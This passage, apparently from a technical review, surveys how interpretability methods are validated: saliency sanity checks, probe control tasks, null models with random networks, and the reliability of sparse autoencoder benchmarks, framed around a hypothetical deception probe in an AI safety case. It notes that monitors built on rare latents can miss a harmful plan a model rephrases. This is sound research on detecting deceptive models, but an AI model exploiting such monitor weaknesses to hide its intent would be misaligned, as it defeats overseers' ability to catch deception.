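Here *S* is the saliency map (no longer the class score), *Mₜ* is a model trained on task *t*, and *M′* is a random model. A method can look insensitive to randomisation on one task, while its saliency maps change a great deal on another.

To show this, they designed tasks in which the correct map differs from what an untrained network would highlight. One used pairs of photos, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso when applied to the trained network and both objects when applied to a random one. It therefore passed the kind of test it had previously failed, and plain gradients passed too. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that this requirement may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

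Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with using the test to rank methods, because random noise gets an excellent score. A noise map looks different each time, so its similarity before and after randomisation is close to zero. Plain gradients are noisy, which also improves their score. Guided Backprop substantially outperformed plain gradients when Binder and colleagues covered the image regions that each map ranked highest and measured how much the classifier's score fell.

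They also explain that a good map might change only a little, because randomising some layers may barely change the network's computation. If only the output layers are randomised, anything the early layers filter out still cannot affect the output. Strong activations also tend to remain important. If a unit receives equally many strong and weak inputs, and the strong ones are ten times as large, new random weights will make the weak ones matter more only a few per cent of the time. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network and found that its outputs before and after were still clearly correlated.

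*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two later versions of the test to try to repair these faults. The first averages each map over about 50 slightly altered copies of the image, to reduce the advantage of noisy methods. The second randomises the whole network and measures the relative rise in the map's entropy, or how disordered its values are. This avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. The second version reversed the original ranking and placed Guided Backprop above plain gradients. No method was best throughout, and some sometimes ranked below a map of random values. But every method's maps changed at least somewhat when the network was randomised, so all the methods passed if the only requirement was that the model had some effect.

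The verdict on Guided Backprop therefore looks doubtful, but none of the test's critics has refuted the principle behind it. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, likewise treats sensitivity to the model as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Practice has been slow to change, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still randomises from the output layer down and takes low similarity as a sign that its maps show what the model detects.

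### Control tasks for probes

A similar suspicion applies to probes. Developers train a probe, so it may have learned the task itself instead of detecting something the model had already computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the vectors that ELMo, an early language model, produces for each word in context. Earlier probes had been about 97% accurate, which people took as evidence that the model represents grammar.

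Their control task uses the same sentences and the same 45 tags, but each word in the vocabulary gets a tag at random and keeps it everywhere. "Cat" might always be a verb. No grammar could help with this, so a probe has to memorise the tag of each word. The score they propose is:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
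|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest can memorise nearly any tagging, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such a probe, did not reliably help. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that the word is easier to recognise from that layer.

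The consistency of the random labels matters, and people can easily lose it when they adapt the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. Suppose the developer of the deception probe has 40 scenarios with 25 responses each. If engineers flip a coin for every response, any probe's accuracy on held-out responses will be about 50%, so they learn very little. If they flip one coin per scenario, a probe that can recognise scenarios will do well on new responses from those scenarios. A high control score would then give them reason to suspect that the deception probe is recognising scenarios too.

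They can remove that shortcut by holding out whole scenarios. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) similarly held out whole chains of thought, because activations from the same chain are strongly correlated. They also ran control tasks. Their probes predicted whether inserting an activation from the written reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, would produce the correct answer. The average AUROC was 0.84 for one of the two models.

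Selectivity also has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The control task doesn't closely resemble the real one, because the best strategy for it is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By the selectivity formula it was the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the assumption that only the probe, and never the model's representation, can contribute to success on random labels. But a representation that identifies the word already contains most of what the control task requires.

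*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative, which is to measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising takes many bits, so a probe that memorises scores worse even if it ends up accurate. Selectivity is still worth measuring because it takes little compute and a value near zero is a clear warning. A high value is harder to interpret, and comparing selectivity between very different kinds of probe is risky.

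### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers have also randomised one component of a model while leaving the rest alone. When a language model processes a word, its attention mechanism gives the words in the text weights that sum to one, then takes a weighted average of their vectors. A large weight does not by itself show that the model based its answer on that word.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this in recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of reviews. They shuffled the attention weights among the words and found that the output often hardly changed. They could also often find a very different set of weights that produced nearly the same output. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be *the* explanation of it.

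Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other weights, so replacing them separately for each input allows more freedom than any trained model has. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. One of the stricter controls they proposed was to make all the attention weights equal and retrain. On some datasets the resulting model did just as well, so attention wasn't contributing much and there was little to explain. Another control was to retrain with different random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary between training runs. They also trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention weights. These weights helped less than the original ones when transferred to a simpler model that sees each word without its context.

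Neither side won outright, partly because they wanted different things from an explanation. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) still uses attention as an example of a supposedly transparent mechanism that critics found unfaithful. I think Wiegreffe and Pinter were right about the controls. Shuffling a component can show that the model can reach a given answer without it, but the model may still have used it.

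### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found small regions of its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 regions and a threshold of one in a thousand, about ten will pass by chance.

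*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a worse one underlying it. The paper defines a "dead salmon" as a full analysis that still returns an explanation when researchers run it on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Examples already exist for saliency maps, probes, causal methods and sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, find apparently interpretable features in random networks.

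The paper's own demonstration uses BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive. Many combinations of layer and direction reached p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance, even though the network was untrained. The correlations are easy to explain, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests and don't expect the correlations to survive that correction.

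The probe is harder to dismiss because it can predict sentiment even from a random network's activations. A random network still turns different words into different vectors and passes a scrambled version of them from layer to layer. If "terrible" appears mostly in negative reviews, a probe can learn to detect its trace, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment.

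The paper separates four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the random seed, the sample or the settings, or the researchers tested many things and forgot to correct for it.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A search for a single "deception direction" would fail this way if the model had no such direction.
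- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: researchers show that a probe can decode a concept, then report that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and randomised controls deal with much of the mismatch. The paper calls non-identifiability the deepest problem. In its example, a tiny network has two units, A and B, that both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. The explanations "the network uses A" and "the network uses B" both predict every output correctly, so neither more data nor a preference for simple explanations can decide between them. Switching A on while the input is off turns the output on, which rules out the explanation that the network uses only B. Larger networks have the same ambiguity, and researchers have found many incompatible circuits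 for one behaviour.

### What the random networks scored

The paper repeated three probing experiments on trained models and compared each model with 100 randomised versions of it. In the first experiment, probes read sentiment from the trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a large margin, but at no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. The trained model's advantage over the random networks tended to grow in later layers.

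In the second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers scored significantly above the random networks, and their advantage was much smaller than their advantage over simple guessing. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the individual words.

The third experiment looked for a "world model". Other researchers had reported that language models represent the locations of places along simple directions, so that a linear probe can read latitude and longitude from the activations. The randomised versions of a small model, Pythia-160M, kept their trained embeddings (the initial vector for each token) but had random layers after that. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones,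 and the difference was clearly significant by the last layers, so the trained layers do seem to add some spatial structure. But the embeddings already contained most of what a map drawn from the probe's predictions would show.

A deception probe that does little better than its random counterparts can still be a useful alarm. But the developer can no longer claim that it detects information the model contains but doesn't reveal in its output, which is usually the reason for examining the model's internals.

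### Choosing a null model

A null model is a system that lacks the structure under study but is otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. Neural networks are unusually convenient in this respect, since nobody can build a brain with the same anatomy and random connections. The paper suggests several null models, and they support different conclusions:

| Null model | What stays the same | What a higher score on the real model suggests |
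|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Training contributed something |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The trained vector for each token as well | The layers added something to the individual words |
| One block of layers random | Everything else the model learned | That block matters to the result |
| Random rotation of the activations | Distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular axes, such as single neurons |
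| Partly trained model | Whatever the model had learned by then | Later training contributed something |
| Shuffled labels | The real activations | The activations have some relation to the labels |

Some randomisation tests are useless for some methods. A linear probe trained on rotated activations will score the same as one trained on the originals, because it can learn weights that undo the rotation. Shuffling the labels takes the least compute for a probe, but it is a weak test, because a probe can beat the shuffled-label baseline by learning any pattern in the words that correlates with the real labels. Retraining the whole model on shuffled data, as Adebayo and colleagues did with small classifiers, is not feasible for a frontier model.

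For the deception probe, a sensible minimum comparison would be a model with trained embeddings and random layers. A harder comparison would use a different trained model that reads the transcripts but didn't write the responses and had no intent to deceive. If a probe on that model's activations does as well as the original probe, the original has probably found something in the text, and the developer has no evidence that it detects the first model's intent.

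Even this comparison can't show that the score measures deception. The lie probes that turned out to respond to disobedience might well beat every null model in the table, because a trained model represents disobedience and a random one doesn't.

### Running the test

Suppose the deception probe has an AUROC of 0.91 on held-out responses. Engineers make 20 copies of the model with trained embeddings and random layers, run the same transcripts through each copy, and fit and test a new probe on each. The 20 scores range from 0.81 to 0.89, with an average of 0.85. The formula for the p-value is:

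p = (1 + number of null runs at least as good as the real one) / (B + 1)

*B* is the number of null runs, here 20. None of them reached 0.91, so p = (1 + 0) / (20 + 1) = 0.048.

To see why 20 runs are enough, suppose training the layers made no difference to the score. The real model's score would then be one more draw from the same distribution as the null models' scores, and each of the 21 scores would be equally likely to be the highest. The real model would score highest by chance one time in 21, or 4.8% of the time. The extra 1 in the formula counts the real run among the 21. Without it, the engineers would get p = 0, which 20 runs can't justify.

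With 20 runs, a single exception raises p above 0.05. If one random copy had scored 0.92, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 runs, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099, and each exception raises p by less.

The p-value shows only that the difference is unlikely to be luck, and the size of the difference matters more to a safety case. The probe beats guessing by 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, but it beats the average null run by only 0.91 − 0.85 = 0.06, so most of its apparent success doesn't depend on anything the layers learned. A second probe with an AUROC of 0.78, whose null runs averaged 0.55, would look worse in a paper that reported only AUROC, but its advantage over the null would be 0.23, almost four times as large. The second probe would be better evidence that the trained layers represent something related to deception, even if the first makes the better alarm.

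Researchers sometimes divide the difference by the spread of the null runs to get a Z-score, which can make a small difference look large. In the experiment on locations, the final layers had a Z-score of about 25 against the random networks, although the paper describes the improvement in the trained layers as slight. The random networks all scored nearly the same, so even a small difference was many times their spread. A developer should also report the difference in its original units.

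The null runs also have to include every choice that the engineers made with the real model. Suppose they tried 32 layers and reported the best. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 by luck would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%. The engineers could divide the threshold by 32, but then they would need at least 639 null runs for any layer to pass. If they instead compare the real model's best layer with the best layer of each random copy, twenty runs are enough again.

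### Reporting the result

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts the test inside a longer procedure. It treats an explanation as a simpler model that should answer a chosen set of questions about the real one. The error of an explanation *e* is:

L(e) = average over questions *q* of D(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* predicts)

*D* measures how far apart the two answers are. For a probe, the questions are the labels of the test examples, the permitted explanations are linear classifiers, and *D* counts mistakes. For a claim about a circuit, a question might be how removing a component changes the output. Researchers are free to choose all three, but according to the paper they should state their choice, because it can favour the explanation they already had in mind.

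The recommended workflow has six steps:

1. State the behaviour and inputs to explain, the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error remains with the best explanation.
3. Work out whether the evidence supports one explanation or several, and report all of them if there are several.
4. Estimate the uncertainty by repeating the analysis with different seeds, samples, checkpoints and settings.
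5. Compare the result with explicit null models.
6. Say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

The paper doesn't require this in exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. A safety case is at the opposite extreme, because the developer is asking other people to rely on the answer. Most of the steps also take little computation. Engineers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty, and a null model with random layers needs no training. The third step is harder because researchers don't yet know in general which questions would single out one explanation of a large network.

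## Tests against known answers and repeated runs: the case of sparse autoencoders

A randomised control shows what a method scores when there is nothing to find. Researchers can also plant known features in artificial data and count how many a tool recovers, or measure the same tool twice and see whether the score changes. They have run all three tests on sparse autoencoders, and several scores routinely used to rank them did badly.

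### How researchers train and score an autoencoder

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder chooses the coefficients *z* for an activation *x*, and the decoder holds the dictionary's directions and adds them up to produce a reconstruction *x̂*. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent. The standard training objective is to minimise

L = average of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ )

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total size of the coefficients, so a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. Some newer designs replace this penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active. TopK, for example, keeps only the *k* strongest for each token, and BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a whole batch of tokens.

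The objective doesn't mention meaning. Researchers hope that a dictionary which reconstructs activations well from a few latents will contain the features that the model itself uses. Nobody has a list of those features to check against, so people rely on indirect scores:

- Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures, calculated in the same way as for activation readers.
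- Automated interpretability uses two language models. One reads texts on which a latent is strongly active and describes what they have in common. The other uses the description to predict which further texts activate the latent, and the score is how often it is right.
- Sparse probing picks the one latent (or the few) that best separates, say, French text from other text, and measures how accurately a classifier can do the job with that latent alone.
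- Causal editing, in a benchmark called RAVEL, replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still lets it say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and success at leaving the others alone.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the models' initial weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with noise of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they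 fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word had a different vector each time.

The interpretability scores were based on 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. A language model received a description of each latent and texts with some tokens marked, and had to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest model, the results for trained and random networks overlapped, and only the control with random input was near chance. The random copies of the smallest models scored noticeably worse than the trained versions, which fits an earlier finding that this kind of score separates trained from random networks with a single layer. The gap narrowed as the models grew, which is a concern because people want to use the score on frontier models.

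One latent from a random network suggests why. It responded to the word "small", and the describing model wrote that it concerned adjectives of size. A description like that predicts the latent's activity quite well, even though the network has computed nothing about size and has only turned the same word into a similar vector each time.

Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. The autoencoders picked up a difference between trained and random networks, but the average interpretability score did not show it. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming autoencoders learn nothing from training.

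### Planting the answers

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial data with a known right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, setting the dictionary size and the number of active latents to the correct values. This made the test easier than one on a real model, where nobody knows either number. To measure recovery, they compared each original direction with the most similar direction the autoencoder had learned.

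In the easier version, every feature was equally common. Three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, learned a close match (cosine similarity above 0.8) for 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them.

In the more realistic version, some features were active on about one example in 16 and others on as few as one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

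An autoencoder can reconstruct this well with the wrong dictionary because there are many more directions than dimensions. Many different groups of 20 directions add up to nearly the same activation, and the training objective does not favor the group that generated the data. Mathematicians who work on dictionary learning already knew that the problem often has no unique solution.

For safety, which features the autoencoders recovered matters more than how many, and almost all the recovered features were among the most common. In Roger Grosse's sketch of a safety case, the developer watches for "features of high concern" that almost never fire on benign text. In this experiment, the autoencoders missed features that rare, and the explained variance did not reflect this.

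The planted features were independent of each other, unlike those in a real model. But the same four designs performed similarly on a separate benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, TopK's average similarity to the true features was 0.64, and the others ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, with explained variance between 77% and 84%. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to the tests on a real model, so these results don't show that developers should switch to it.

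### Freezing half of an autoencoder

For those tests, Korznikov and colleagues used activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They trained ordinary autoencoders with 73,728 latents, and compared them with three kinds that could learn only in part:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random and never change. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
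- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting position. The encoder learns as usual.

These are the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices):

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
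|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's main claim is that the frozen versions match full training on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures use the best frozen version for each score. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, so no single frozen autoencoder matched the trained one on all three scores. Choosing the best version for each score is a reasonable way to show that a score alone can't certify an autoencoder, since one counterexample is enough, but it is a less reasonable way to estimate how much training contributes.

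The soft-frozen version needs the most care because its latents can still move. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a latent held at a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction stays close to it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying that close to any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the soft-frozen latents can't line up with real features except by chance.

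This inference is too strong. A direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start *s* can be written as

d = 0.8s + 0.6u

where *u* is a direction at right angles to *s*. Training is free to choose *u*. Since a random *s* is almost at right angles to any particular feature, training can point *u* at the feature, and the latent then has a similarity of about 0.6 with it. That is far from a perfect match, but it's also far from the 0.02 expected of unrelated directions. A soft-frozen autoencoder could therefore learn a good deal about the model's features.

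The researchers' follow-up partly addresses this objection. When they raised the limit to 0.95, the maximum similarity a latent could reach in this way fell to about 0.31. The causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, while explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691. Causal editing therefore seems to depend surprisingly little on the decoder's directions.

Two of the baselines also leave the encoder free to learn, which matters for interpretability and sparse probing. Those scores depend only on when a latent is active, and the encoder decides that. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, showed this directly by shuffling the directions in a trained autoencoder's decoder. He also tried an autoencoder that was random throughout:

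| Autoencoder | Sparse probing, five latents | Automated interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Entirely random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling had no noticeable effect on the sparse probing and interpretability scores. A frozen decoder is therefore a weak test of either score, and the frozen encoder is a better one. The frozen encoder did worse than full training, scoring 0.638 on sparse probing against 0.721 (guessing gets 0.5), and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

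All three scores were clearly lower for the entirely random autoencoder, so training does affect them. But its sparse probing score was still high, at 0.744, so a safety case that reported "74% accuracy on sparse probing" without the random comparison would mislead most readers.

### Measuring the same autoencoder twice

Chanin mainly studied SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for autoencoders. Many of its scores depend on random choices, such as which latents to sample or how to split the data for a probe. He ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different seeds, so any difference between the five scores was noise in the measurement.

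Two of the suite's scores are new. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. The tester deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias goes away. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession, then measures how much more this harms that probe than the probes for other professions.

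| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

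The last column gives the smallest score gap worth taking seriously between two autoencoders that were each measured once. Suppose two autoencoders are equally good and each measurement has a standard deviation of σ. Variances add, so the difference between the two scores has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2. If σ were known exactly, the difference would stay within 1.96 × σ√2 ≈ 2.77σ in 95% of such comparisons.

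But σ isn't known. Chanin has only an estimate, *s*, from five runs, and five runs can easily give too small a value. The usual remedy is to replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's t-distribution with 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, which is 2.776:

minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

In the TPP row, the standard deviation is 0.021, so the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.021 ≈ 0.083. The autoencoder's average score is only 0.094, so someone who measured a rival once would need a score of about 0.177, nearly double, before concluding that the rival was better.

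The row for sparse probing with one latent gives a minimum reliable difference of 0.035, which is larger than the 0.029 by which the fully trained autoencoder beat the frozen decoder (0.721 against 0.692). The comparison is rough, because Chanin measured a different autoencoder on the same layer of the same model, but it suggests that one could not have told the two apart from a single run of each. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, and the difference was still not statistically significant. Some of the apparent match between frozen and trained autoencoders may therefore reflect a metric too imprecise to detect small differences.

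More runs help. If someone averages *S* runs for each autoencoder, Chanin's formula becomes

minimum reliable difference = t × s × √(2/S)

with *t* taken at 2*S* − 2 degrees of freedom. He writes that this comes to roughly 1.6*s* for three runs and 1.0*s* for five. Those figures leave out a factor of √2, and the formula actually gives about 2.3*s* and 1.5*s*.

A claim that one method is better than another must allow for luck in training as well as noise in measurement. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and found that only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that could confidently be distinguished from chance. On some scores, including sparse probing with one latent, a different variant won with each seed. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Chanin, found that only about 30% of features reappeared when they retrained the same autoencoder with a different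 seed. A developer who finds a "deception" latent should therefore retrain the autoencoder with a new seed and check whether the latent reappears.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, repeated the measurement on reworded inputs, testing how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. In TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2, an early language model, common latents nearly always stayed active. For rare latents (those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time), the share that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as the number of active latents allowed per token rose from 32 to 128, while reconstruction improved. When more latents are allowed, the last ones selected are almost tied in strength with those just excluded, so a small change of wording is enough to swap them.

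Some of these changes are correct, since a latent that tracks a particular word should stop activating when the word disappears. Huang and colleagues also raised the share by almost nine percentage points by adding a term to the training objective. But a monitor that relies on one rare latent could miss a harmful plan because the model phrased it differently, and higher explained variance would not rule this out.

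### Reliable scores can still be wrong

A metric is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if that result is correct. A very noisy score can't be very informative, but a score with no noise may still measure something irrelevant. The repeated runs above test only reliability.

To test whether SAEBench scores are valid, Chanin used a synthetic model with 16,384 known features, many arranged in hierarchies where a feature could be active only when its parent was. He trained 35 autoencoders on it and ranked them by how closely their directions matched those of the known features. He then used rank correlation to compare this ranking with the one produced by each SAEBench score, where +1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

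Sparse probing did fairly well. With 16 latents, its correlation with true quality was between +0.49 and +0.87, depending on the task. But it barely separated the autoencoders on the simplest tasks, where nearly all of them scored over 99% accuracy even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

At its usual setting, TPP had a correlation of about zero with autoencoder quality. SCR's correlation was +0.65 when the tester deleted 10 latents but −0.64 when the tester deleted 500, which means better autoencoders tended to score worse with 500 deleted. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder from the true features, and it scored lower on SCR at the usual setting than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

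Chanin also found SCR and TPP at fault in a test that needs no ground truth. He trained four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on. SCR fell for two of the four autoencoders even at its usual setting. Reconstruction, sparse probing, interpretability and RAVEL's main score all improved, which suggests that the autoencoders were not getting worse. Chanin recommends that people stop using SCR and TPP.

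Both scores had passed the randomised control, dropping to roughly zero for the shuffled and entirely random autoencoders. A score can distinguish trained autoencoders from random ones and still be useless for distinguishing good ones from mediocre ones.

Explained variance has the opposite problem. It reliably measures reconstruction, but people mistakenly treated it as a measure of whether the autoencoder had found the model's features. In Chanin's tests, reconstruction error was by far the most consistent way to tell autoencoders apart, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 14, compared with 5 to 7 for the best version of sparse probing and 1.8 for interpretability. Yet explained variance was 71% while three designs missed more than nine-tenths of the planted features.

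### The case for autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves, and their data support that reading. They compared full training with frozen versions 30 times for each score, across three layers in two models. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so those without a significant result could easily include real differences too small to detect.

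Causal editing had little chance of showing a difference between trained and frozen autoencoders on two of the three layers, where all of them scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, the average of complete failure at altering the chosen fact and complete success at preserving the rest. The trained autoencoders may simply have been bad at editing on those layers. That doesn't count in their favour, but it does mean that the frozen ones only matched a poor result. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* that the way researchers control the size of an edit can also change such comparisons.

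After his audit, Chanin recommends reporting reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's main score. He thinks the 113-dataset version of sparse probing is the most reliable apart from reconstruction. These scores agree reasonably well when they rank very different autoencoders, but the average correlation between their rankings of similar ones was only +0.08. These results don't show that autoencoders are useful in practice, where they have often performed worse than plain probes.

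Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of the frozen baselines. Later researchers mostly accept the criticism and try to build better tests. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) worked with image models and used thousands of photographs that people had already labelled with details such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They looked for latents whose activity matched a label, then edited photographs to change one labelled detail and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off.

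Both of Klotz and colleagues' scores fell sharply for an untrained autoencoder, and the one based on edited photographs fell almost to zero. Of three existing scores, one barely changed, another was higher for the untrained autoencoder, and the third failed on one of two datasets. They also found that a larger dictionary matches more labels by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. Anyone who reports an autoencoder score could do this subtraction without training another model.

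Even a corrected score is an average, so it can't show that the one latent a safety case depends on works well. That latent might be excellent even if the average is poor, and the developer could establish this with labelled cases of deception, if it had them.

The random comparison can also improve a result that holds up. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, a common stage of training in which a model imitates example answers, leaves a recognisable trace in the model's activations. Citing Korznikov and colleagues, the researchers repeated the analysis with random directions in place of the trained autoencoder. The trace still appeared, about 17 standard deviations from chance, compared with about 16 for the trained autoencoder on a different measure. The researchers therefore stopped describing it as a finding about autoencoder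 features. They tried only one set of random directions, so they can't say that any set would work. But they now know that the trace can be detected without a trained autoencoder, and that detecting it is no evidence that the autoencoder's features mean anything.

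## Causal tests: changing the measured quantity and watching behaviour

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Researchers test whether the model uses it by intervening on the activations, and many regard this as the strongest kind of validation. If a direction in the activations encodes deception, changing the activation along that direction should change whether the model deceives. This reasoning is sound, but researchers have found several ways for a wrong explanation to pass the test.

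### Ablation, patching and interchange

Much of this research uses one small task, in which GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers score the model by the logit difference, which is its raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The average over such sentences is about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

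The simplest intervention is ablation. A researcher runs the model on the sentence but replaces one component's output with zeros or with its average over many sentences. If the logit difference falls sharply, the component was contributing to the answer.

Activation patching replaces the output with something more specific:

1. Run the model on a source sentence that starts "When John and Mary went to the store" and is otherwise the same. Store the activation of one component.
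2. Run the model on the original sentence, but overwrite that component's activation with the stored one.
3. See how the answer changes.

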